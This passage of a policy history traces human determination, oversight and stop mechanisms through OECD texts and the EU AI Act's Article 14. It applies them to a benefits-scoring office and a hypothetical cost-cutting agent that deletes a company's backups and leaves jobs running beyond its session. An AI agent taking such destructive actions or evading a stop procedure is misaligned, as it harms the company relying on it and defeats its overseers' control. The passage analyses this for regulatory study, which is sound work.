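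The chapter's references suggest other sources. They include the 2017 opinion in which the European Economic and Social Committee called for a human-in-command approach, the OECD's own privacy guidelines, papers on the GDPR, and a contribution on AI and the "right to informational self-determination". The chapter also cites a 2018 report by researchers close to the Asilomar circle, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped to produce, but that report is about people using AI maliciously.

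The Recommendation's preamble cites earlier OECD standards on privacy, cryptography, digital security, consumer protection and the conduct of multinational companies. It mentions work on AI in other international forums without naming any. Two members of the expert group, Rotenberg and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, came from privacy organisations. Data protection is therefore a more likely source for "human determination" than Asilomar, although the group's membership does not show who proposed the phrase.

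The Recommendation's closest wording to principle 16 is in its definition of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD defined this as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", while Asilomar's principle had "human-chosen objectives". The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Asilomar's phrase was part of a statement about what people should do, whereas the OECD's definition assumed that people had set the objectives. A system pursuing a goal that nobody had given it would therefore have fitted the definition badly.

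### What "capacity for human determination" asked for

The phrase "human determination" appears in principle 1.2, which the OECD titled "Human-centred values and fairness". Under the first half of the principle, "AI actors" should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, equality and labour rights. AI actors are the organisations and individuals with an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. Under the second half, they should implement "mechanisms and safeguards" for these values, "such as capacity for human determination". These should be "appropriate to the context" and in keeping with the state of the art.

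The OECD defined five terms in 2019, including "AI knowledge" and "stakeholders", but not "human determination". The phrase can mean the act of settling a question, as when an official determines a claim, or self-determination, a person's control over their own life. In case A, the official holds the capacity under the first meaning and the claimant holds it under the second. The phrase comes just after a list containing dignity and autonomy, which favours self-determination. The word "mechanisms" favours the first meaning, because an organisation can build a decision point into a procedure much more easily than it can build in a person's control over their life.

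The OECD's 2019 wording required little. "Such as" makes human determination one example of a safeguard, so an organisation could choose a different one. "Capacity" requires only that a person be able to decide. "Appropriate to the context" lets an organisation argue that its own context needs no human decision.

The reference to the state of the art is reasonable for most purposes, because a rule should not require techniques that do not exist. It works badly for loss of control, because if nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable system under human direction, a system that escapes human control can still be consistent with the state of the art.

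The OECD placed the phrase "human determination" among rights and values rather than safety. The abstract of its 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence in Society* lists human determination and safety separately among the challenges that AI raises. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) likewise presented the principles as centred on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

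The OECD (2024) later reviewed how governments had put each principle into practice, in a report to its Council dated 24 April 2024. Its examples under principle 1.2 included assessments of a system's effect on human rights, privacy rules, quality labels for ethical AI, and projects to reduce bias. None involved a person deciding in place of a machine or overruling one. The report mentions Article 22 of the GDPR, the older European rule on solely automated decisions, but under transparency, as the source of a "right to explanation". The OECD did not use it to illustrate human determination, though it would have been an obvious example.

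Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference between the two sets of guidelines, though he thought the EU's clearer and more detailed. The detail matters a good deal for human control. The EU guidelines at least include the option of deciding not to use a system in a particular situation, whereas the OECD's principle indicates only that a person should perhaps be able to decide something, without specifying what.

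### Stopping a system under the 2019 text

In 2019, Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, had no rule about stopping a dangerous system. It had three parts. Systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk, including under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that people could analyse a system's output. They should also manage risks at every phase of the lifecycle.

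None of the three required that anyone be able to override a system or switch it off. Traceability helps after something has gone wrong. Risk management might lead a careful organisation to install a stop procedure, but the principle did not mention one. The only reference to ending a system's use was in the definition of the lifecycle, which recognised that people may decide to retire a system but did not require that the decision take effect.

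The EU experts asked for more than this in the same months, since their draft and final assessment lists both included a question about a "stop button". Two European Commission officials sat in the OECD's group, and the EU draft was published in December 2018, before the group's last two meetings. The group therefore had access to the idea, but the records do not show whether anyone proposed it.

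### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Governments revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 they changed only the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024 ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which changed the principles.

| Subject | 2019 | Since May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives in the definition of an AI system | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" (changed in November 2023) |
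| Autonomy as a value | "Autonomy" | "Autonomy of individuals" |
| Example of a human safeguard | Capacity for human determination | Capacity for human agency and oversight |
| Misuse | Systems should stay safe under foreseeable misuse | The same, and human safeguards should also address misuse and unintended uses |
| Stopping a system | A remark in a definition | A clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning |

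The revised definition dropped "human-defined objectives", the phrase that most resembled Asilomar's "human-chosen objectives". According to the OECD, the change was meant to clarify that a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and the new text also reflects that some systems keep evolving after deployment. The new wording fits capable systems better than the old one, because a system that pursues an aim nobody wrote down can now count as an AI system. The committee approved the definition on 16 October 2023, two weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit, so the summit did not cause the change.

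The small change to "autonomy of individuals" separates two meanings that "autonomy" had in the 2019 text, a human value and a property of machines. It also ties the value to each person's own life, as medical ethics does with patient autonomy, and leaves out any collective choice about what to hand over to machines.

The 2024 phrase on oversight keeps most of the limits of the 2019 text. It is still an example introduced by "such as", and still depends on the context and the state of the art. The added words about misuse cover use outside a system's intended purpose, intentional misuse and unintentional misuse.

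The new clause on stopping systems, Principle 1.4(b), covers any system that threatens to do undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that such a system can be overridden, repaired or safely taken out of service when necessary. The OECD adds in its background note that this should happen "by human interaction", but those words are not in the principle, so an automatic cut-off that no person controls would seem to satisfy the principle itself.

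The clause is stronger than anything in the 2019 text in two respects. Only its first trigger involves harm, so the clause can apply without anyone showing that a system has injured someone or violated a right. It also does not refer to the state of the art. Governments could have included such a limit, as they did in the next paragraph, on protecting the integrity of information, which applies only "where technically feasible". An organisation that could not stop its system would have to argue that a working stop mechanism was not "appropriate", which is harder to defend than saying that the technology does not exist yet.

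The weakness of the 2024 clause is that it doesn't name who must act. In 2019, principle 1.4 asked "AI actors" to ensure traceability and manage risk, whereas the new clause says that mechanisms "should be in place". The Recommendation does call on all AI actors to implement every principle according to their roles, but, as with Asilomar's principle 16, a developer and a company using its system could each expect the other to act.

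### Why governments made the changes

The April 2024 report to the Council proposed most of the revisions and gave reasons for them. It based its argument for oversight on the risk of misuse. Because AI systems are adaptable, people can use them for tasks their designers never intended. Malicious actors may use them for cyberattacks or disinformation, and human error, technical failures or unforeseen circumstances can lead to unintentional misuse. The OECD concluded that the principle could call for safeguards, including the capacity for human agency and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle", a phrase that the adopted clause omits.

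The report gives no reason for dropping "determination". The new phrase is the title of the EU experts' first requirement, and by April 2024 the EU's AI Act was in the last stages of the legislative process. The report also recommended adding privacy to the heading of the same principle, partly to align with priorities in the proposed Act. Alignment with the EU is therefore the most likely explanation for the new wording, though the OECD did not say so. The EU also drew on the OECD's work, adopting its definition of an AI system in the Act.

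Concerns about loss of control prompted the clause on stopping systems. The report suggested a reference to mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems in light of discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it calls a key topic at the UK's summit in November 2023 and at the summits that were to follow in Korea and France.

This is the clearest evidence in the OECD's texts that the worry about losing control changed a principle. That worry entered through the AI safety summits, more than six years after Asilomar, and had little to do with the human determination clause of 2019. It also seems not to have come from existing government measures. The report's examples of national measures under principle 1.4 were impact assessments, records of data and laws on self-driving cars, and none concerned shutting a system down.

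The OECD thus gave separate reasons for two changes that a reader might take for one. It presented human oversight as an answer to misuse, and the power to override or retire a system as an answer to loss of control. The phrase "losing control" appears in the report, which was marked for official use when the OECD issued it, but not in the Recommendation. The Recommendation uses "undue harm" and "undesired behaviour", so someone who reads it alone could easily take the clause for ordinary product safety. In its public announcement, the OECD (2024) attributed the revision to the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI, and listed privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity as the subjects that the new text addressed more directly.

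### The expert group on AI futures

By then the OECD had another group of experts, on the future of AI. Its three co-chairs in 2023 were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of Germany's labour ministry. Schönstein had been on the OECD's 2018–2019 group. Russell had co-written the 2015 paper on meaningful human control of AI systems, and Rossi had advised the Future of Life Institute. Russell and Rossi gave the OECD a closer personal link to the Asilomar circle than its first group had provided.

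After the G7 group of large economies asked the OECD to work on generative AI, the co-chairs and 14 other experts took part in an online discussion on 31 May 2023. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023) summarises their views without attributing them. One written contribution came close to discussing loss of control. It argued that some general-purpose models may acquire dangerous capabilities "inadvertently or by default", and that regulators could oblige developers to evaluate systems for "dangerous capabilities and alignment". It also rejected voluntary compliance, on the grounds that the threat of harm was too great to trust developers to assess the risks properly before releasing products.

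Other participants took the opposite position. One warned regulators not to let AI "panic" displace an open and flexible regime, and some wanted rules on applications rather than on the technology itself. Such rules would work well for case A, where the harm comes from using a score on benefit claims, but less well for a model whose dangerous abilities are the same whatever a customer uses it for.

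Participants also discussed "algorithmic disgorgement", a sanction under which an authority orders an organisation to delete a model that it built with flawed data. This lets the state stop a system, but the sanction is meant to punish unlawful conduct, and it depends on the organisation still being able to find and delete every copy.

The OECD published its policy paper, *Assessing future AI risks, benefits, and policy imperatives*, on 14 November 2024. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI regulation, the paper emphasises the need for proactive AI governance. Governments can pursue that general aim without any rule on keeping control of a system. The paper came six months after the revision, so it cannot account for the new clause, although the group's earlier discussions may have contributed.

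### Guidance for companies in 2026

In January 2026, two OECD committees approved a more practical text, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It applies the OECD's general method for responsible business conduct to AI (OECD, 2026). Under this method, a company should build responsible conduct into its policies, identify harm that it causes or might cause, stop or reduce that harm, check whether the measures work, report on them, and help to remedy the harm. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD describes its practical examples as illustrations, not a checklist.

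It does more than the Recommendation to identify who should act, dividing companies into three groups. The first supplies what AI development needs, such as data, money, chips and cloud computing. The second actively takes part in designing, building and running systems, and the third uses AI in its own products or operations, whether or not it is a technology company. Most of the examples concern the second group. In case B, the cloud provider, the agent's developer and the company that wants to cut its computing costs would all have responsibilities, and the developer would find the most help in the text.

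The guidance includes a box on "temporary or permanent suspension of the functioning of the AI system" and another on preparing a response plan before deployment. Both make the 2024 clause easier for managers to put into practice. A response plan is especially useful for an agent, because the company must know in advance which accounts, scheduled jobs and connections to close when it stops the agent.

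The OECD also wants companies to involve workers so that AI will "supplement human work rather than automate it away". Principle 16 contains no such preference about delegation. The OECD's reason is the workers' interests, but a system is also easier to switch off when staff can still do the work.

### The OECD's texts in the benefits office

In case A the benefits office is an AI actor because it operates the scoring system. Under the 2019 text, the official's power to depart from the score provides a capacity for human determination, but it is uncertain whether it still does when the official has no time to use it. The clerks in Poland's job centres could refuse a profile but almost never did. The European guidelines on Article 22 would treat such involvement as token, but the word "capacity" could be read to mean that a formal power is enough.

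The claimant may gain more from principle 1.3, on transparency. In 2019 the OECD asked AI actors to enable people whom a system adversely affects to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In 2024 it added the sources of data to the information that people should receive, but only "where feasible and useful". The claimant can now ask for more information, but the office can now refuse by arguing that providing it is not feasible or useful.

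The 2024 wording on oversight helps if officials start using the score in a way nobody planned. For example, the developer may have designed the score to show which files need a closer look, but officials begin to treat a low score as a reason to reject the claim. The office needs someone who compares many files to catch this use outside the intended purpose.

The clause on undesired behaviour could apply if an audit found that the system ranked single mothers low. The office can easily repair or retire a scoring program, so the mechanism exists. But the clause does not specify who has to find the behaviour undesired. In Poland, most local job centres wanted the profiling changed, while the government kept it.

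The simplest scoring systems may also no longer count as AI. Since November 2023 the definition has required a system to infer from its input how to generate its output. A formula that adds up points according to a fixed table arguably infers nothing, so the office might escape the principles by using a simpler tool.

None of this covers the decision to introduce scoring, but some national measures that the OECD collected do. Canada requires federal institutions to complete and publish an assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and the Netherlands has made an assessment of fundamental rights mandatory when public authorities use algorithms. Both requirements apply while someone can still choose not to delegate.

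### The OECD's texts and the company's agent

Under the 2019 text, the company in case B could have met almost every expectation without being able to stop its agent. The text included human determination as a way to respect rights and democratic values, and an agent that deletes the company's backups usually infringes neither. The company should also have kept records and managed risks, including those to digital security. Good records would have let it identify the deleted backups, but only after the deletion.

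The 2024 clause fits this case much better. Deleting the backups is plainly undesired behaviour, even if nobody outside the company suffers, so the company should be able to override the agent, repair it or take it out of service. The word "safely" also matters, because ending the session while the agent is halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish. A company that can only end the session therefore does not fully meet the clause.

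The clause depends on somebody noticing that a system risks causing undue harm or is behaving in an undesired way, but it does not ask anyone to watch for this. Watching falls under human oversight in principle 1.2, which the OECD justified by pointing to misuse, whereas the company in case B is using its agent as intended. The OECD says that its principles complement each other and that people should consider them as a whole, so a sensible company would combine the two clauses. A company that reads them separately could install a reliable way to stop the agent but have nobody in a position to know when to use it.

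## 2020–2026: human oversight becomes EU law in Article 14

The OECD's clause on stopping AI systems does not specify who must supply the means to stop them. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires the provider, the party that develops a system, to build it so that people can override and stop it. The deployer, the party that uses the system in its work, must appoint people who are able to do so. Both duties cover only high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products. The EU postponed both duties in July 2026, and neither applies yet.

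### Four forms of oversight in the 2020 White Paper

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper to consult the public about a possible law on AI. The term "human oversight" was fairly new to the Commission. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) found it in neither the Commission's 2018 AI strategy nor its December 2018 plan. The Commission probably took the term from its expert group, whose guidelines the White Paper drew on.

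The Commission wanted binding requirements only for high-risk uses, and it proposed a two-part test. The sector had to be one where significant risks are common, such as healthcare or parts of the public sector, and the particular use had to be likely to create them. A hospital's appointment software would normally not count as high-risk, because its faults rarely do serious harm. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces, would always count as high-risk.

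The Commission listed four forms that human oversight of high-risk uses could take. The last column below applies them to case B, the company with the cost-cutting agent.

| Form of oversight | The Commission's example | In case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviews the output before it takes effect | Only a human may reject a claim for social security benefits | An employee approves each deletion |
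| The output takes effect at once, and a person can review it afterwards | Software rejects a credit card application | An employee reads through the day's deletions, which is too late if no copy exists |
| A person monitors the system and can intervene or deactivate it | Someone uses the stop button in a driverless car | Staff follow the logs and can end the session |
| Designers limit what the system can do | A driverless car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable | The agent has no permission to delete anything |

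The first example is almost exactly case A, the benefits office. If the Commission had made it a rule, no office could have let software reject a claim, even where a law allowed it. Article 14 contains no such rule.

Monitoring with the power to deactivate a system fixes a weakness in the expert group's human-on-the-loop approach, which covered monitoring during operation but not intervention. Limits built into the design work without anyone acting while the system runs, so they are the only form of oversight that can keep up with a fast agent. But they cover only what the designers thought of, which is the problem Greene saw with open-ended tasks.

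The White Paper's list of forms of human oversight has no equivalent of human-in-command, the expert group's term for people deciding whether, when and how to use a system. The Commission called the list non-exhaustive, so it may not have meant to exclude human-in-command. Elsewhere in the White Paper, it assumed that humans set and program the goals an AI system pursues, much as the OECD had in its 2019 definition.

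The Commission also proposed to give each duty to whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. A developer can address risks that arise during development but may have little control once a customer uses the system, so the deployer should then take over. The division of work in Article 14 comes from this proposal.

### Parliament's clause on regaining control

The European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, and in October 2020 its Legal Affairs Committee attached a complete draft regulation to such a request. Article 7 of the draft, in the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), requires full human oversight of high-risk technologies at any time. It also requires that people be able to regain "full human control" when needed, including by altering or halting the technology. Because regaining control implies having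 lost it, this clause comes closer to the worry about losing control than anything in the White Paper.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, went further. Under it, technical complexity should never prevent a deployer or user from at least triggering a fail-safe shutdown, halting the system or returning it to an earlier safe state. Under the OECD's 2019 wording, by contrast, an organisation could cite the limits of the state of the art as a reason for not providing these options. To return to an earlier state in case B, the company would need copies of everything the agent can change, stored where the agent cannot reach them.

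The committee had already softened its text. The first draft, quoted in Statewatch's *European Parliament*, applied to all AI and called for people to be able to retrieve control "at any time". The corresponding paragraph in the version of 8 October covers only high-risk technologies and replaces "at any time" with "when needed".

Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (European Parliament, 2020), lists "human-controlled" AI among the principles for the new law. *Parliament leads the way on first set of EU rules* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) gives self-learning systems as the example. If one of their functions could be dangerous and seriously breach ethical principles, people should disable the learning and restore full human control.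 In a January 2021 resolution on military and civilian AI, Parliament again wanted people to be able to correct or disable AI that behaves in unforeseen ways (Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*).

Parliament cited several documents at the head of its October resolution, including the GDPR, the expert group's guidelines, the OECD Recommendation, the White Paper and its own 2017 resolution on robotics, but not the Asilomar principles. Parliament was already discussing a kill switch for robots when the Asilomar conference met, so its interest in stopping machines probably did not come from the conference.

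### From the 2021 proposal to the adopted Act

The Commission, which was not bound by Parliament's draft, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It left out the clause on regaining full control and the recital on complexity. It kept the stop button and also let the overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation, an option missing from the White Paper's list.

The expert group had used nearly the same words in 2019 to explain human-in-command, but there the people in command oversaw a system's whole activity. The Commission's proposal gave the choice to whoever was assigned to oversee the system, who might be a junior official handling a single case.

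Griesel and Matschak asked how anyone could meet such intensive requirements with a system whose purpose is to save money by deciding autonomously. A company gains little by automating decisions to reduce staff costs if it has to pay people to understand and monitor the software.

The legislators eased this tension slightly. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), a guide to putting the proposal into practice, quotes a requirement that overseers "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. The adopted Act requires them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The change is realistic, because nobody fully understands a large neural network, and a strict reading of the proposal could have kept such networks out of every high-risk use. But it also lets organisations use systems that nobody fully understands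 for high-risk purposes.

Other changes made the text stricter. The stop procedure must now halt the system "in a safe state", and oversight must be proportionate to the system's level of autonomy as well as its risks and context. The expert group had tied safeguards to autonomy in its December 2018 draft but dropped the link four months later. The legislators also moved the requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority from a recital into the binding text, and they made deployers responsible for meeting it.

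Parliament tried to extend oversight beyond high-risk systems. In 2022 its Legal Affairs Committee proposed a recital stating that AI systems should respect general principles, including human agency and oversight (European Parliament (2022)). In June 2023 the full Parliament voted to put the principles into a new Article 4a. Every organisation covered by the Act, including the company in case B, would have had to make its "best efforts" to develop and use AI so that humans could appropriately control and oversee it. The article would not have helped much, however, because Parliament specified that organisations could follow the principles through existing provisions and standards "without creating new obligations".

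The final Act has no Article 4a, but that article's definition of human agency and oversight appears almost word for word in recital 27. The recital attributes the definition to the expert group and calls the group's seven principles non-binding. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital does not itself impose obligations on companies.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

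Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Because oversight must be effective, an inspector has grounds to reject an arrangement that exists only on paper. The requirement does not extend to earlier stages, and the Act as a whole does not cover research, testing and development before a system's release. Article 14 therefore does not require that anyone be able to stop a system that its developer is still training.

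Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This aim applies particularly where the risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The paragraph does not list damage to property among these risks or make human control an aim in itself.

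Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible". It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, either instead or in addition. A credit-scoring company could, for example, build in a screen where staff can change the result and instruct its customers to have a second person check unusual cases. Since the provider identifies both kinds of measure, the deployer depends on a company that may never have seen its offices or caseload.

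Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
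- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that enables people to do these things, but it does not require anyone to do them or to approve each output. A fully automatic system could comply if its overseers could follow what it was doing and reverse its results. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict such a system if it made decisions about individuals.

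Only paragraph 5 requires approval beforehand. When a remote biometric identification system matches a face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is a response to automation bias, since two people who check independently are less likely to make the same mistake.

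EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Griesel and Matschak point out that the Commission said in a 2021 policy document that it wanted a human always to make the final decision in these fields. The exemption does not contradict this, because one person may still have to decide, but it removes the extra protection in areas where a mistaken match can cost someone their liberty.

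### What deployers must do under Article 26

The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The data protection guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR had already used authority and competence to distinguish meaningful human involvement from token involvement. Under the GDPR, however, weak involvement only changes how a court classifies the decision, while under the AI Act, appointing an overseer without authority is itself a breach.

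Article 26 also contains duties that concern the system as a whole. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Of the high-risk rules, this duty to suspend use comes closest to requiring deployers to take back decisions delegated to an AI system.

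Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system. The expert group's first draft would have given workers a say in how such systems operate, but the Act gives them only a right to be informed.

A company that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, so the office in case A might not face one.

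### The benefits office as a compliance exercise

The office in case A first has to establish whether its software is a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Providers can claim an exemption for software that only does preparatory work, but never for software that profiles people, and calculating a score from a claimant's circumstances is almost certainly profiling. The software might still fall outside the Act, because the definition of AI, which the EU took from the OECD, may not cover a fixed table of points.

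If the software does count and the office bought it, the seller is the provider. The seller has to explain what the score measures and where it is unreliable, for example if tests showed it was less accurate for claimants with irregular incomes. If the office had written the software for itself, it would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

The office then has to decide who the overseers are. The officials who sign decisions are the obvious choice, and they can interpret a score and override it. But they cannot easily do the monitoring, which involves comparing many files, so the office probably needs an analyst as well. Article 14 allows the office to divide the five abilities among several people but does not require it, so an office that names only its front-line officials could believe that it has complied.

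To address automation bias, the seller could add a warning next to each score. That might satisfy a literal reading of paragraph 4, which requires only that officials be able to "remain aware" of that bias. Hiding the score until the official has written down a first opinion would be a more serious measure, but it takes longer, and the seller has little reason to offer it if offices buy the software to save time.

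The seller has to make sure that the software lets officials override the score, and the office has to make sure that they can use this power in practice. The clerks in Poland mostly could not. Under Article 26 an inspector could ask whether an official with forty files a day has the necessary support, or whether one who must justify every override to a manager has the necessary authority. The Act does not set a maximum caseload, so the inspector would have to argue that forty is too many.

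The office can easily stop the scoring by switching it off. The officials then go back to reading files, and no claim changes as a result. The official at the desk need not be able to switch it off, as long as someone with an oversight role can.

Under the AI Act, the office must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. As a public body, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must describe how people will oversee the software. A claimant who suffers a serious disadvantage can ask the office to explain the system's role in the decision. Claimants still cannot refuse to be scored, though the expert group's first draft would have let them.

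An office could take all these steps and still have officials who sign whatever the score suggests. The seller would have enabled them to disagree, and the office would have trained and authorised them. A low rate of overrides, like the one in Poland, would not by itself show an inspector that the office had broken the law.

### Would the company's agent fall under Article 14?

The agent in case B is probably not a high-risk system. For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only systems used as safety components in running it, and an ordinary company's servers are not critical infrastructure. The agent is also not a safety component of a regulated product. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and Annex III does not list cutting computing costs. Article 14 therefore does not apply, however many permissions the company gives the agent. Developers of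 the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which depend on the model's capability rather than its use.

If the company instead told the agent to rate its freelancers and end the contracts of the weakest, the agent would be making decisions about working relationships, which Annex III covers. The Act would then treat the company as the system's provider, because it had given a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. It would have to meet the design requirements in Article 14 for software that another firm built and that the company may be unable to alter.

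But if the agent closed a freelancer's account on its own initiative to save money, that would not make it high-risk, because nobody intended it to evaluate people. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. This works well for a scoring program, whose purpose changes only when somebody changes it, but less well for an agent that chooses its own intermediate steps.

If Article 14 did apply, the stop procedure would be the hardest part. "A halt in a safe state" suits a machine that can stand still, whereas much of what an agent has set in motion can outlast its session. To reach a safe state, the company would have to do roughly the following:

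- end the agent's session and any other agents or programs that it started
- withdraw the accounts and access keys that it used or created
- cancel the jobs that it scheduled
- finish or undo work that it left half done

The company can do this only if it has a full record of what the agent did, stored where the agent cannot change it. The agent's developer could not build all of this in, because it does not know the company's network. The developer could offer a stop function and a log, and under paragraph 3 it would have to identify the remaining measures for the company to carry out, such as giving the agent its own accounts that an administrator can close immediately.

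Some effects, such as messages already sent, would remain. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to reverse the output only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that reversal is not appropriate where it is impossible. The text equally supports the reading that an agent should not be able to take irreversible actions without approval, which seems better for high-risk uses.

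The article also assumes that the stop procedure will work when somebody uses it, and does not specifically require testing whether a system might work around it. That assumption is safe for the products legislators mainly had in mind, such as medical devices and scoring software. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation at heart, and products do not normally interfere with attempts to switch them off.

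### Who now decides whether to delegate

Under Asilomar's principle 16, "humans" choose how and whether to delegate decisions. The AI Act divides the choice of whether to delegate among legislators, deployers and individual overseers.

In Article 5, legislators themselves chose to ban certain uses of AI outright. One ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts. French legislators had similarly kept profiles out of court judgments in 1978. Other bans cover manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images, and inferring emotions at work or in schools.

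Several of the "red lines" that Metzinger had failed to get into the expert group's guidelines became law in some form. Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context. If the office in case A scored claimants on their social behaviour in an unrelated area of life, this ban could apply, however much human oversight there was. The article also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The Act's transparency rules cover AI that conceals that it is AI. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems that are exclusively for military use.

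The bans in Article 5 protect people from harmful uses of AI by others, but none prohibits an organisation from delegating a task to AI on the grounds that people could not take it back. AI4People recommended in 2018 that society assess which tasks should not be delegated to AI at all, and Article 5 addresses that question only for abusive uses.

Deployers decide whether to delegate any task that Article 5 does not ban. The head of the benefits office can introduce scoring without showing that it works better than reading files, although the office's impact assessment must cover who might be harmed. The company in case B can give its agent any task that is not banned, without an assessment under the high-risk rules. In both cases the Act regulates how to delegate much more closely than whether to delegate.

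Overseers can decide in each situation whether to use the system. In case A, the official handles each claim separately and can set the score aside for one claimant, which is a real power if the office leaves time for it. This power has no obvious counterpart in case B, because the agent runs continuously and decides for itself what to do next. Staff would have to notice a particular situation before they could decide not to use the agent in it.

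### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU amended the Act to postpone both dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The Annex III rules, which cover benefits decisions, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

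The law firm CMS attributes the delay to practical problems, namely late standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. The legislators did not use the Omnibus to rewrite the oversight requirement. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of them are in Article 14.

The Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes them as covering AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Like the earlier bans, both concern abuse by people.

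Until December 2027, the claimant in case A has to rely mainly on the GDPR. The wait may be longer if the office already uses its software, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

Standards will largely determine what providers do. Under the Act, a provider that follows a European standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. It is likely to matter more to engineers than Article 14 itself, because it has to turn phrases such as "properly understand" and "safe state" into things a company can test. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its own guidance on the article, *Human oversight guideline*.

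The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) as still to come. These guidelines concern how the high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management fit with other EU law.

By July 2026 the Commission had also published draft guidelines on transparency and on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. For agents, the high-risk guidelines may matter more than any guidance on stop buttons. If the Commission reads "intended purpose" narrowly, a developer could sell a general agent for office work, ban Annex III uses in its terms, and never have to build a stop procedure that meets Article 14. If it reads the term broadly, a developer that knows its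 customers use the agent to sort job applications would have to build one.

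## Evidence on whether people who check AI decisions keep control of them

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people who can understand a system, disagree with it and stop it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that lawmakers had required such oversight without finding out whether people can do it. He collected 41 documents on algorithms in government, most of them laws and bills. Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's result, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

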